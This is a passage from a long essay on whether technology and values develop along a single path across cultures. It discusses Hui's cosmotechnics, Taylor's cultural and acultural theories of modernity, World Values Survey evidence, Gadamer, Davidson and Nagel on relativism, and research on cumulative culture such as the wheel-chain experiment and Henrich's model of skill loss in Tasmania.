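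*The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* argues that Pinch and Bijker say too little about their social groups and treat the wider society as a separate, later stage of the story. The mountain bike also shows that a settled design can later change. The Victorian clerks, schoolmasters and lady tricyclists in Pinch and Bijker's study all belonged to more or less the same society. This further limits what the study can show about the direction claim, since it is evidence that one culture can contain several possible lines of design, but not that different cultures would follow different lines.

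### Pfaffenberger on needs

Anthropologists are better placed to make that comparison. In his 1992 critique, Pfaffenberger divides the "standard view" of technology into three beliefs. The first is that necessity is the mother of invention. The second is that an object's function is what it really is, while its meaning is surface decoration. The third is that technology has developed in a single line from simple tools to complex machines. The third belief depends on the first two. If everyone has the same needs, and function has nothing to do with meaning, then societies can differ only in how far along that line they are.

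Pfaffenberger objected that culture does much to define what people need. He also argued for studying whole "sociotechnical systems", in which tools, skills, the organization of work and the rituals that coordinate the work depend on one another. The Trobriand canoes and their ceremonies are an example. If he is right, tools alone are a poor basis for ranking societies, because they are only one part of such a system.

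This seems true of many needs but less true of the most basic ones. Hunger and typhoid are bad for people everywhere, even if custom affects what they will do about them. A technique that belongs to one system can also still work outside it. Arabic numerals work well for people who know nothing about medieval India or Baghdad.

### Hui's cosmotechnics

The philosopher Yuk Hui goes further than Pfaffenberger and denies that technology is a single thing that cultures can have more or less of. In *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, Hui (2017) defines cosmotechnics as "the unification of the cosmos and the moral through technical activities". Roughly, people who make things are also acting on a picture of how the universe is arranged and how one should live in it. Since cultures have different pictures, there are many cosmotechnics.

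Hui sets up the problem as a pair of opposed claims, in the manner of Kant. The first is that technology is universal among humans, because tools everywhere extend the body and store memory outside it. The second is that particular cosmologies enable and constrain technology, so there is no single technology. In *The Question Concerning Technology In China*, Hui calls the first claim almost impossible to deny, and discusses the anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan's distinction between technical tendencies and technical facts. The wheel is a tendency, something people are likely to invent anywhere, while its spokes are a fact, which depends on local accidents. Hui doubts that this distinction can explain why techniques became so diverse, or why invention went faster in some places than in others, and he thinks the missing part of the explanation is cosmology.

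Much of this comes from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. In a lecture first given in 1949, Heidegger argued that the essence of modern technology is a way of relating to the world in which everything appears as stock to be measured and used. A river, for instance, becomes a supply of water power. He contrasted this with the Greek idea of *technē*, in which a craftsman brings something forth. Hui accepts that technology involves a whole understanding of the world, and thinks Heidegger's criticism of modern technology matters more now than ever. But he objects that Heidegger allows for only two kinds of technology, the Greek and the modern European, and treats the second as "international", meaning that it becomes detached from the culture it started in. In a notebook from the 1940s, Heidegger guessed that a communist victory would make China "free" for technology. Hui thinks this leaves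 out what technology had meant in China before.

Hui's answer begins with a deliberately startling hypothesis, that technics in the sense of certain European philosophers never existed in China. He means that Chinese thinkers did not have that concept, not that China had no tools. They wrote instead about the relation between *Qi* and *Dao*. *Qi* here means utensils (a different character from the *qi* that means breath or energy), and *Dao* is the way, which has no physical form. In a story from the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, the butcher Pao Ding explains to a duke how he cuts up an ox. Bad butchers hack through bone and need a new knife every month, while good ones cut through tendon and need one every year. Pao Ding finds the gaps between the joints, and his knife is still sharp after nineteen years. He credits the *Dao*, which he values above skill, and the duke says the explanation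 has taught him how to live. Hui takes the story to mean that nobody can perfect a technique just by perfecting the tool.

The practical aim, which Hui calls "technodiversity" in later work, by analogy with biodiversity, is to have several technological futures to choose from. A slogan that Mao Zedong proposed in 1957, about catching up with the United Kingdom and outstripping the United States, takes the opposite for granted, since a country can only catch up with others if they are all on the same road. Hui sees the technological singularity as the far end of that road. In his view, belief in progress towards it helps to put the whole world on one "global axis of time". He does not argue that a singularity is impossible, and nothing in the theory of cosmotechnics would settle that. He is refusing to treat it as the only future on offer. (Charles Taylor makes a related case about modernity,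 which he thinks takes different forms in different cultures.)

### Objections to Hui

One objection to Hui is that the same physics applies everywhere. Pao Ding's blade stays sharp because it doesn't hit bone, and a butcher in Denmark who cut the same way would get the same result without having heard of the Dao. Hui can accept this and still claim that the two butchers would understand their work differently and that it would have a different place in their lives. If he claims only that, cosmotechnics is compatible with Bostrom's conjecture, because the two cultures could end up with identical capabilities. Hui's phrase "enabled and constrained" suggests a stronger claim, that a cosmology affects what people are able to do, but the story of Pao Ding doesn't show this.

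Critics can also ask to see a second technical tradition that works. Hui's 2017 essay includes a diagram of one candidate, the clock tower that the official Su Song designed in eleventh-century China. A waterwheel drove it, and it had an escapement, a model of the heavens and a chain drive, nearly eight centuries before Lawson's bicycle. The court wanted accurate astronomy because the calendar was bound up with the emperor's standing under heaven, so the machine did join the cosmos and the moral order. European clockmakers later achieved the same capability with falling weights and a different escapement, and often for a different purpose, since they built many of their clocks for churches. However, Su Song's clock is nine hundred years old, and the essay offers no present-day counterpart, such as a power grid that differs from others because its builders had a different cosmology.

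Hui says his own essay is too slight to be a programme, and that non-European cultures must first work out the history of their own technical thought. He also points out that modern technology reached much of Asia through military defeat. This is a good reply to anyone who takes today's uniformity as proof of a single line. Engineers in Shanghai and Stuttgart agree partly because they learned from the same textbooks, so, like Bell and Gray, they are not independent cases. But this only weakens the evidence for a single line and doesn't show that there are several. And if technical capability wins wars, other lines of development may be possible but fail to survive.

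Perhaps the hardest objection is that the phrase "a culture's technology" implies that cultures are closed off from one another and uniform within. Buddhism came to China from India, printing went from China to Europe, and different Chinese schools understood *Qi* differently. Hui anticipates some of this. He distances himself from traditionalists who treat a tradition as a fixed substance, and he describes the relation between *Qi* and *Dao* as changing in response to crises, including the spread of Buddhism. He is not nostalgic either, since he thinks there is hardly any way back to older ideas of nature and wants to reappropriate modern technology rather than give it up. But his account is less helpful for deciding what belongs to one culture rather than another, which somebody must do if every culture is to systematize "its own" cosmotechnics.

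### Where convergence is likely

These critics give little reason to doubt that separate societies would develop many of the same capabilities. This is probably true of capabilities that nearly everyone wants and that can be achieved in only a few ways. Any society that wants a nuclear reactor, for example, has only a handful of suitable isotopes to choose from, whatever its beliefs. We have much less reason to expect similar technologies where many designs would work or where people want different things. Inca knotted cords and Sumerian clay tablets, for instance, were both used to keep accounts but otherwise have little in common.

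The evidence therefore supports a much weaker claim than Heilbroner's "grand avenue". Societies that keep looking will probably find many of the same capabilities, but the order in which they find them, the form they take and the purposes they serve are not fixed. Order can matter a great deal along the way. A society that learns to make vaccines before it learns to engineer viruses is much safer than one that learns them in the reverse order, although both end up with the same two capabilities.

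## Is there a standpoint outside every culture?

Societies could end up with the same technical capabilities and still disagree about what people owe their parents, or what the technology is for. Many social theorists have expected them to agree on those things too, because they thought modern science and modern attitudes both came from people giving up false beliefs. If that is right, modern people see what anyone would see after giving up the errors of their own culture, and their outlook does not belong to one culture among others. Charles Taylor has made one of the best-known cases against this idea.

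### Taylor's two kinds of theory

Taylor (1992), in *Modernity and the Rise of the Public Sphere*, distinguishes two ways to explain how the modern West came about. A cultural theory explains it mainly as the rise of a new culture, with its own understanding of the person, nature and the good. An acultural theory explains it by a change that any culture could go through, such as the growth of reason or the move from villages to cities. Taylor compares this change to a function that can take any culture as its input. Someone who holds an acultural theory can still think that some cultures were readier for the change than others, as long as they define the change without mentioning any particular culture.

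People who dislike modernity often hold acultural theories too. In Matthew Arnold's poem "Dover Beach", the "Sea of Faith" is draining away from the world's shores. A believer who mourns that and an atheist who celebrates it are describing the same loss of belief. Taylor counts only a few exceptions, including Nietzsche, who thought modern science reflected particular values, and Max Weber, who traced capitalism partly to the religious concerns of Protestants.

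Taylor's objection has four steps.

1. Acultural theories describe modern attitudes as what remains when people lose their old beliefs. On such a theory, people become individualists because that is how anyone behaves once religion and custom stop holding them back.
2. But Western modernity rests partly on a moral outlook of its own, a positive view of the person and the good, which the loss of older beliefs would not produce by itself.
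3. Acultural theories therefore misclassify this outlook. They treat it as something people discovered, or they overlook it because they assume that people have always seen themselves this way.
4. Having treated it as a discovery, they wrongly expect every society to arrive at it after losing its illusions.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. One of Taylor's examples is the "affirmation of ordinary life", roughly the view that work and family are central to a good life and not just the background to something higher, such as contemplation or heroism. It seems doubtful that losing a belief could produce a view like that. Suppose a man stops believing that God ranked kings above peasants. He has one less reason to treat people unequally, but he still needs a reason to treat them as equals, and he could just as well conclude that nobody owes anybody anything.

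A defender of the acultural view can answer that the extra ingredient was also a discovery. Germ theory came from a few European laboratories and is true everywhere, and perhaps the equal worth of persons is like that. An outlook can originate in one culture and still be culture-free in content. Taylor needs the further premise that the Western outlook is one defensible view among several, which he asserts but argues for only briefly. He does show that anyone who calls individualism a discovery has to defend it as a good way to live, not just point out that its rivals have faded.

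Theopolis Institute's *Theories of Modernity* (2016) takes Taylor to mean that people adopt acultural theories more for their political usefulness than for their power to explain, because these theories allow a quick verdict for or against modernity. That may explain their popularity, but they could still be true. Taylor also thinks people mistakenly fear that a cultural theory would make value judgments impossible. In his view, people can still compare outlooks, although comparing modernity fairly with medieval Christendom would be very hard.

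### What Taylor concedes

Taylor makes a large exception for science. He says "we have established" the validity of natural science since the seventeenth century and the efficacy of the technology that accompanies it. In his view, every society sooner or later has to acquire this efficacy or be dominated by others, who will impose it anyway. So he accepts that the story of people "coming to see" certain truths is partly right. His one qualification is that science grew up in the West in close symbiosis with a particular culture.

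The first of these two concessions is about truth and the second is about power, which can spread things that have no universal validity. In the late nineteenth century, Japan's government bought steamships and built telegraph lines under pressure from the Western powers. In 1883 it also opened the Rokumeikan, a hall in Tokyo where officials and their wives waltzed with foreign guests, partly in the hope that Europeans would treat Japan as an equal and renegotiate their treaties. The government had much the same political motive for the ships and the waltzing, but only the ships depended on facts that hold everywhere.

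The same government gave Japan a constitution in 1889 that based the state on an unbroken line of emperors, whom official doctrine traced back to the sun goddess. Taylor's argument would lead one to expect this kind of combination. He objects to what he calls the "Enlightenment package", the assumption that science, secularism and individualism come together, so that a society that adopts one must adopt the rest. *Modernidad hermenéutica en Charles Taylor* (Gracia Calandín, 2010) discusses the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's question of whether Taylor's approach leaves modernity with any universal characteristics. The lecture implies that it leaves at least two, the validity of science and the efficacy of technology. A supporter of the linear-progress narrative who cares only about technical content could accept nearly everything Taylor says.

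### Below the level of belief

Taylor also objects that acultural theories treat the change to modernity as a change in what people believe. Explicit beliefs depend on a background that people rarely put into words. Someone leaving home walks out as if nobody has dug a huge pit outside the door, usually without holding that as a belief. Taylor thinks some of this background comes from culture. Young people who bow to their elders and speak to them in low voices treat them as having a certain dignity, even if their language has no word for it. He places rituals, symbols and works of art between these habits and explicit doctrine.

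Taylor's main historical example is the public sphere of the eighteenth century. People had always recognized a general opinion, which each generation picked up from the one before. The new idea was that strangers could work out an opinion together by arguing in newspapers, pamphlets and coffee houses. Taylor remarks that a complete list of who met whom would look fairly similar for both kinds of opinion. Much of the difference was that participants in the public sphere understood their separate conversations as parts of one discussion. That discussion required printing, but printing did not produce it. The Puritan minister Cotton Mather used the same technology to stock small bookshelves for the sons of respectable families, so that each boy would take religion to heart in private.

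In *Two Theories of Modernity*, Taylor (1995) concludes that modernity is a move "from one constellation of background understandings to another". This makes it much harder to claim a standpoint outside culture, because people cannot decide against an assumption they have never noticed, as they can against a doctrine. Anyone who claims to have shed every inherited assumption can speak only for the ones they know about. However, not all background understanding is cultural. People everywhere rely on the ground to hold them up, and Taylor admits that he is on more controversial territory when he also counts people's sense of time, God and the good as background.

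### Have values converged?

The fourth step of Taylor's argument concerns a testable prediction. Modernization theory, which was most influential in the 1950s and 1960s, held that economic development changes a society's values in a predictable direction. Marx had similarly claimed a century earlier that the more developed countries show the less developed ones their future. Later versions expected industry, cities and schools to make people more secular and individualistic.

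The political scientist Ronald Inglehart and the sociologist Wayne Baker tested the theory in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000). They used three rounds of the World Values Surveys, covering 65 societies and 75 per cent of the world's population, to compare societies on two dimensions. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and reflects answers about religion, obedience in children, national pride, divorce and respect for authority. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include support for gender equality and tolerance of gay people and foreigners. *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) reports that two such dimensions accounted for over half the variation between countries on more than twenty questions, and that the same two reappeared in a later round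 with 23 new countries.

Inglehart and Baker found that economic development went together with values that were more rational, tolerant, trusting and participatory. But a society's Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or Communist heritage continued to shape its values even as it developed. Members of different religions within one society differed much less than the societies did from each other. A German Catholic is therefore likely to have more in common with a German Protestant than with a Catholic in the Philippines. Inglehart and Baker concluded that schools and mass media pass these differences on as part of a national culture.

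A review of a later book, *Modernization, Culture Change and Democracy*, quotes Inglehart as saying that countries' value systems are moving in the same direction but "have not been converging". These can both be true. For example, if acceptance of divorce rises from 30 to 50 per cent of people in one country and from 50 to 70 per cent in another, the gap remains 20 points.

Inglehart, in *Modernisation, Cultural Change and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, a lecture with nearly the same title as the paper, also explains that secularization can spread while the number of religious people in the world grows, because secular societies have far fewer children. If 100 secular people have 80 children, 100 religious people have 150, and all the children keep their parents' outlook, the religious share rises from 50 to 65 per cent in the next generation. Inglehart compares the simple version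 of modernization theory to a train that people board in an agrarian society and leave at a predestined industrial one. He thinks history changes direction after that, because people who take survival for granted start to care less about growth at any cost. He also reports that large majorities in all twelve Islamic countries in the fourth round considered democracy the best form of government, although people there rejected many other things about the West. This fits Taylor's view that the parts of the "package" can be separated.

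In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) used a longer run of data, covering 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They chose 40 questions about values asked in all seven rounds of the surveys. For each question they calculated every country's average answer, put the answers on a common scale and measured how widely the countries spread around the overall mean. The spread grew over time for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 per cent on euthanasia and 42 per cent on the importance of obedience in children. Their second measure, a country's distance from the world median, also rose on average.

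In their first surveys, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis called obedience an important quality in a child. In their most recent ones, the figures were 18 and 49 per cent. Canada and Hong Kong are a better test of modernization theory because their incomes followed a similar course, from about $25,000 per person in 2000 to about $50,000 two decades later. Both populations became more accepting of homosexuality, but the gap between them grew by half. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong.

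However, the average trend was small, and a few questions about personal freedom accounted for the largest changes. In the 33 countries for which Jackson and Medvedev had data from all three decades, values grew further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s but not significantly further after that. Wealth remained the strongest predictor of which countries had similar values. Geographical closeness became a better predictor over time, which suggests that neighbouring countries were becoming more alike while the regions drew apart.

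A modernization theorist could say that this divergence is temporary. Suppose every country's score rises steadily from 0 to 100 over forty years, but one country starts twenty years after another. The gap between them grows from 0 to 50 points in the first twenty years, stays there for the next twenty and disappears by year sixty. Researchers who looked only at the first twenty years would find divergence. Jackson and Medvedev allow that Saudi Arabia and Qatar may not have been rich for long enough to become more secular. This explanation works less well for Pakistan, where support for obedience rose. It also gives no date for convergence, so it is about as hard to refute as Bostrom's conjecture about technology.

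Everyday manners have also changed in a common direction while continuing to differ between cultures. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports both findings from a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 norms for ordinary situations.

All these surveys record people's explicit beliefs. Large majorities in Egypt and Sweden might both choose "democracy" on a form while having very different ideas of how a citizen relates to a ruler. So the surveys count against the prediction of rapid convergence, but they hardly test Taylor's claims about background understanding. They also show that countries can share a science without sharing values. Pakistan has generated nuclear power since the 1970s, while Australia bans it despite having more uranium than any other country.

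### A culture of no culture

The anthropologist Sharon Traweek found a distinct culture even among particle physicists, who would be good candidates for a group without one. She spent years with them at two laboratories, SLAC in California and KEK in Japan. In *Beamtimes and Lifetimes* (1988), she described "a culture of no culture", whose members longed for a world without temperament, gender or nationalism. They prized objectivity above almost everything else, and this shared ideal was a large part of their culture.

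The physicists also had many ordinary customs. They took untidiness as a sign that a colleague was thinking about more important things. They told jokes about rival laboratories, including one that nobody at Fermilab, near Chicago, could "experimentally tie their shoes". Young American researchers heard that group work was cooperative and had to find out for themselves that the people who got permanent jobs were competing. American physicists thought a majority vote was the wrong way to decide scientific aims, but most of their Japanese colleagues thought the opposite.

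Some of these differences affected the machines. One group that Traweek studied could regularly take apart and adjust its detector, which helped the group rule out other explanations of a result. A detector at KEK was built for stability. Its funders expected it to run for a long time, and the laboratory's relations with its parts suppliers made improvised changes difficult.

Traweek's evidence shows that physics is not culture-free in practice, but it does not show that the results depend on the customs. In 2001 teams at SLAC and KEK, the two laboratories she studied, both reported that particles called B mesons decay differently from their antimatter counterparts. The quantity they measured would be zero if there were no such difference. SLAC's figure was 0.59 and KEK's was 0.99, each with an uncertainty of about 0.15. As both teams collected more data, their figures converged on about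 0.7. The test was not fully independent, because the teams had learned the same theory and included people from many countries. But if local habits had determined the answer, more data would probably not have brought the figures together.

A Science Musings column (1992) suggests that the hardest part of studying groups such as physicists is finding something original to say about people who may be much like everyone else. Their jokes and untidy desks could probably change without much effect on physics. Their ideal of objectivity matters more because it gives them a reason to publish errors and check each other's figures. This part of their culture may partly succeed in removing the effects of culture from their results.

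### From a starting point to a result

Perhaps physicists could do without these particular customs, but the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer gave a more general reason to think that nobody can inquire without inheriting something. In *Truth and Method* (1960), he argued that people can understand a text or another person only by bringing prejudgments to it. His German word, *Vorurteil*, usually means prejudice. Gadamer accused the Enlightenment of being prejudiced against prejudice, and he wanted to recover the word's older sense of a judgment made before all the evidence is in.

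A reader of Rogers's account of Los Molinas probably takes the villagers' word "hot" to refer to temperature, and has to revise that guess before the story makes sense. Without any expectations about the word, the reader would have had nothing to correct. Gadamer thought that people revise their prejudgements in this way all the time, and so are not trapped in the outlook they start with. He also thought that two different outlooks, or "horizons", can merge into a wider one.

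Other writers have used similar ideas to argue that culture is unavoidable. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. All inquiry starts from prejudgements.
2. Inquirers get their prejudgements from a tradition.
3. Therefore all inquiry starts within a tradition.
4. Therefore no result is independent of a tradition.

The second premise is largely true of people. (The anthropologist Clifford Geertz even said that there is no human nature independent of culture.) But the first premise doesn't imply the second. A newly hatched chick pecks at small round things without being taught, so it starts with expectations that didn't come from a tradition. An inquirer needs some starting point, but it takes a separate argument to show that this must be cultural.

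The step from 3 to 4 is a bigger problem. An old method for finding the square root of 2 is to take any positive guess, divide 2 by it, and use the average of the two numbers as the next guess. Starting from 1 gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Starting from 10 gives 5.1, 2.75, 1.74, 1.44, 1.4145, and then 1.4142. The method needs a starting guess, but every positive guess leads to the same answer.

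The method also shows how the starting point can matter. Starting from −1 leads to the negative square root of 2, about −1.4142, and starting from 0 gives no result because the method would require dividing by 0. Every inquiry starts somewhere, but this doesn't settle whether different inquirers will reach the same result, different but equally good results, or no result. That depends on the subject and on how they correct their mistakes. The answer could easily be different for the height of a mountain than for the best way to honour the dead.

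A defender of step 4 can argue that people inherit their methods as well as their starting guesses. People learn from their tradition what counts as evidence, and if its standards are bad, they may never notice their errors. This is probably why some mistaken medical practices lasted for many centuries. But some corrections depend little on local standards. A leaky canoe will leak whatever its builders believe, and people in any tradition have reason to care. Claims about the meaning of a ritual allow fewer corrections of this kind. Step 4 may therefore be true of some results and false of others, and the first three steps are not enough to determine which.

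### Three replies to relativism

One way to defend step 4 is to say that people can state results only in their own culture's concepts, and that other cultures divide up the world so differently that nobody can compare the results. The American philosopher Donald Davidson attacked this idea in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974). He took a wholly different scheme to mean a language that nobody could translate into ours, then asked what evidence would show that such untranslatable noises were a language at all.

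Davidson argued that to interpret strangers, we have to assume that they are right about most ordinary things. If a man makes the same noise every time he points at the rain, an interpreter guesses that it means "rain" by assuming that the man can see the weather. Without that assumption, the interpreter could not work out what the man means or what he believes, because each has to be inferred from the other. An interpreter can therefore recognize a disagreement only where the two already agree about a good deal. Davidson pointed out that the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who held that Hopi and English contain different pictures of the world, used English to explain the Hopi picture.

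Davidson's argument is a strong reply to the idea of sealed-off cultures, although it allows for many partial differences between them. Taylor's claim that the languages of different cultures are "often mutually untranslatable" need not conflict with it, because an English speaker may be able to learn a word that has no English equivalent. Rogers, for example, explained the villagers' word "hot" in a few sentences. Understanding the villagers' categories doesn't show whether theirs or the health worker's are correct. Davidson's argument can't settle that on any particular point either, but it does remove one reason for thinking that nobody ever could.

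Thomas Nagel argues in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that objectivity comes in degrees. A view is more objective when it depends less on the position and make-up of the person who holds it. People reach such a view by stepping back and forming a wider picture that includes both the world and their earlier view of it. This picture should explain why things looked as they did from the earlier position. Nobody completes the process, because there is always someone doing the stepping back. Nagel also thought a fully objective picture would leave out some facts, such as what an experience is like.

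At the bridge at Laufenburg, for example, a surveyor who knows only the German height system can say how high the deck is, but one who also knows the Swiss system can explain why the Swiss figure differs. The second surveyor still relies on units and conventions, so this is not a view from nowhere, but it is less local than the first surveyor's. Some views can therefore be less local than others even if none is perfectly objective.

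Nagel's method works best when people agree on what a wider view would have to explain, but they may not agree on this when comparing ethical outlooks. A secular historian may think she has stepped back from medieval Christianity by explaining it as a response to insecurity, while a Christian may think he has stepped back from her outlook by explaining it as a response to comfort. Neither will accept that the other's view is wider.

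The oldest reply to relativism is that it refutes itself. Plato used a version of this argument against Protagoras, who taught that man is the measure of all things. If the claim that every truth holds only relative to a culture is itself true for everyone, it is its own counterexample, and if it is true only for some cultures, people in other cultures can ignore it.

This argument works well against relativism about all truth, but not against more limited kinds. Someone can consistently say that manners, or even moral values, depend on culture without saying that every truth does. A relativist can also accept the second option and speak only to people who already share the relevant assumptions, much as the philosopher Richard Rorty defended liberalism without claiming to stand outside it. Nor does the argument refute Gadamer's main claim that all understanding starts from prejudgements.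 That claim could be true even though he reached it through his own prejudgements, many of which came from Heidegger.

### How much of the thesis survives

After these replies, it remains plausible that people cannot inquire without an inherited background and cannot examine all of that background at once. They can examine any part of it once they notice it, and some of what they learn will hold for people with a different background. So there is no human standpoint outside every culture, but it doesn't follow that every result is true only within a particular culture.

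This version is enough to support Taylor's criticism of the "package". It means that people who say their attitudes are simply what is left when culture is gone need to argue for each one separately. That is easy to do for the effectiveness of boiling water and for most of physics. It may be possible for individualism too, but the surveys do not show that societies inevitably become individualist, and even if they did, that would not show that individualism was right.

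This argument is compatible with the weak form of the direction claim, which concerns only content. But it does rule out treating a lack of interest in other cultures as a sign of objectivity. In Los Molinas, a health worker who knew only about germs could explain why boiling water prevented typhoid. Wellin could explain both that and Mrs. A's different reason for boiling her water. Wellin's view was more objective by Nagel's standard, and he reached it by learning a second culture's way of thinking.

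## Culture as a source of technology

People get most of their techniques by copying others, often without fully understanding why the techniques work. Research on this copying poses a problem for the claim that culture hinders technology more than it helps, as Ayres thought the ceremonial part of culture did. That claim could be true even if people can't get outside every culture, and some of the research supports it by helping to explain why bad techniques last.

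### Geertz on the unfinished animal

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz argued that there has never been a human being who could reason and invent perfectly well without culture. His argument challenges the view that culture is mainly a brake, because that view implies that culture has something to hold back, such as a person of this kind. *The Impact of the Concept of Culture on the Concept of Man*, an essay collected in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973), criticizes the idea that a person consists of layers, with culture on top and biology at the bottom, so that removing the culture would reveal the real human underneath.

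This idea fits an older account of evolution, in which our ancestors' bodies and brains reached their modern form before culture began. Geertz objected that culture began too early for this to be true. Some australopithecines, early human relatives with brains a third to a half the size of ours, already seem to have made simple tools. That was well over a million years before modern humans appeared, so most of the brain's growth happened in creatures that already had some culture. Geertz thought that tools, organized hunting and eventually language gave an advantage to those who were best at learning to use them, which made culture "centrally ingredient" in producing the human animal.

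Cooking is probably an example. Humans have small teeth and short guts for apes of their size, which makes sense if their ancestors had been cooking for a long time, yet people still have to learn how to make a fire.

Archaeologists in Kenya have since found stone tools about 3.3 million years old, which makes the overlap longer. The overlap doesn't prove that culture made brains grow, because a changing climate or life in larger groups could also have favoured bigger brains. Geertz also exaggerated when he wrote that people without culture would have "no intellect". After Nicaragua opened new schools for deaf children in the late 1970s, pupils who shared no sign language created one together. They evidently arrived with a good deal of ability, though they needed one another to turn it into a language.

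The more modest conclusion, that people depend on learned techniques to stay alive, is hard to dispute. It applies only to humans, so it doesn't settle whether machines could do without inherited techniques.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Researchers use "cumulative culture" to mean skills and knowledge that people have built up over generations until no individual could have invented them alone. One example is the preparation of bitter manioc, an Amazonian root that releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in Colombia grate and wash the root, boil the liquid, and leave the solid part for two days before baking it. Just boiling the root removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a cook would notice nothing wrong, but enough poison can remain to do serious harm over several years. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* cites the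 anthropologist Joseph Henrich's observation that people successfully pass on the procedure without knowing the reasons for various steps.

It is less clear how such a procedure could develop. One theory is that clever individuals work out why a technique succeeds and improve it. Another is that people need only keep the versions that happen to work better. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues published a test of the second theory, using students in Lille.

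The students had to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which gives 12<sup>4</sup>, or 20,736, arrangements. A wheel spins up more easily if its weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start if its centre of mass is above the axle and towards the downhill side. The best wheel is a compromise between these two effects.

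Seventy students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries, and all but the first in each chain began by seeing the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. The researchers paid students partly for their own results and partly for those of the next person in the chain. Afterwards, each student predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

The first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres an hour by their last try, and the fifth students averaged 145.7. At those speeds, a wheel covers the metre in about 29 and 25 seconds. The maximum was about 154 metres an hour, so the chains had achieved roughly 70 per cent of the possible improvement. But the average score on the prediction test, out of 10, was 4.6 for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth. Students who guessed would have scored about 3.3 on average, because each question had three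 possible answers, including that the two wheels were equally fast.

In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a theory of the wheel for the next person. This made no noticeable difference to how quickly the wheels improved. Most of the theories were wrong or incomplete, and only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both factors.

However, the students had some feel for the physics. They tended to put the centre of mass either at the axle or in the part of the wheel where it helped. A second team, in Lyon, ran a version of the experiment and emphasized this individual technical reasoning. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, report a third version, with 90 participants in Gothenburg. They reproduced the Lille result but argue that the experiment measures what people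 do and can't show how they think. In their view, learning from others and reasoning about causes are inseparable and probably evolved together.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who concludes that reasoning played no part. But the experiment does show that a technique can improve a great deal without people getting better at predicting how it will behave. The experiment also made improvement fairly easy, because students learned their exact speed after every try. People choosing between two medicines, or two ways of storing grain, usually have to wait longer for a much less reliable result.

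### What Hadza bow-makers know

The Hadza of northern Tanzania, some of whom still live largely by hunting and gathering, make their own bows. Boys as young as three begin copying their elders' bow-making, and over 95 per cent of men own a bow. The bows are powerful. In an archery trial with ten Hadza men, drawing them took a force equal to about 70 per cent of the men's body weight, and the arrows flew at around 45 metres a second.

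Harris, Boyd and Wood (2021), in *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology*, compared what bow-makers believe about bows with what engineers have found. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), the team interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked, for instance, whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow were harder to draw, or if there were a bigger gap between the string and the bow at rest. (For a given full draw, a bigger gap shortens the distance over which the string pushes the arrow, so the arrow tends to leave more slowly.)

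The bow-makers understood some of these trade-offs but not others. Older men did not know significantly more than younger ones, and no small group of experts knew much more than everyone else. Some features of the bows seemed to follow custom rather than an effort to maximize performance.

An interview may underestimate what people know, since a man might feel that a bow is wrong without being able to answer a question about it. The people who first improved the bow may also have understood it better than those who make it now. The Lille experiment helps with this second problem because the researchers could watch the improvement happen. Together, the two studies are good evidence that people can develop and maintain a complex tool with only a partial understanding of it. They don't show that understanding is useless, and Harris notes that the men were more likely to understand some aspects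 of the technology than others.

### Henrich's model of lost skills

If people depend on copying, they can also lose a technique by failing to copy it well enough. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed a mathematical model of how this might happen. Suppose that *N* people are learning a skill, such as making nets, and all of them try to copy the best net-maker of the previous generation. Most end up worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment. In the model, α is how far the most common result falls short of the best net-maker's skill, and β measures how widely the learners' results are spread. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

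−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.577 is a constant that comes from the shape of the curve Henrich chose for the learners' results.

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from having a good person to copy. In a larger group, the best person is likely to be further above the average, by β ln *N* in this model, so the next generation learns from someone better. The gain increases slowly with size, since doubling the group adds only about 0.69β. A wider spread in copying results also helps, because if everyone makes the same mistake, no one improves on the original by luck.

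Average skill holds steady when the two terms cancel out, which happens when

*N* = *e*<sup>α/β − 0.577</sup>

If α is seven times β, the threshold is *e*<sup>6.423</sup>, or about 616 learners. A group of 1,000 would get better at the skill over time and a group of 400 would get worse, even if the individuals in both were equally clever. For a harder skill, with α eight times β, the threshold is about 1,674. If a population fell from 4,000 learners to 1,000, it would start to lose the harder skill while continuing to improve at the easier one.

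Henrich thought something like this had happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, leaving a strait about 200 kilometres wide. When Europeans arrived, the islanders had about 24 kinds of tool, while the people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers. At the Rocky Cape site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared, although stone tools became somewhat finer. Henrich estimated that 800 to 1,000 people were learning any one skill. He started from an estimated population of 4,000 and left out children, the elderly and one sex, since men and women did different work.

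A cold, wet climate does not seem to explain the difference. The peoples of Tierra del Fuego lived in a colder place and also hunted seals, but they had bows, nets and sewn clothing. They made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools.

### Objections from archaeology

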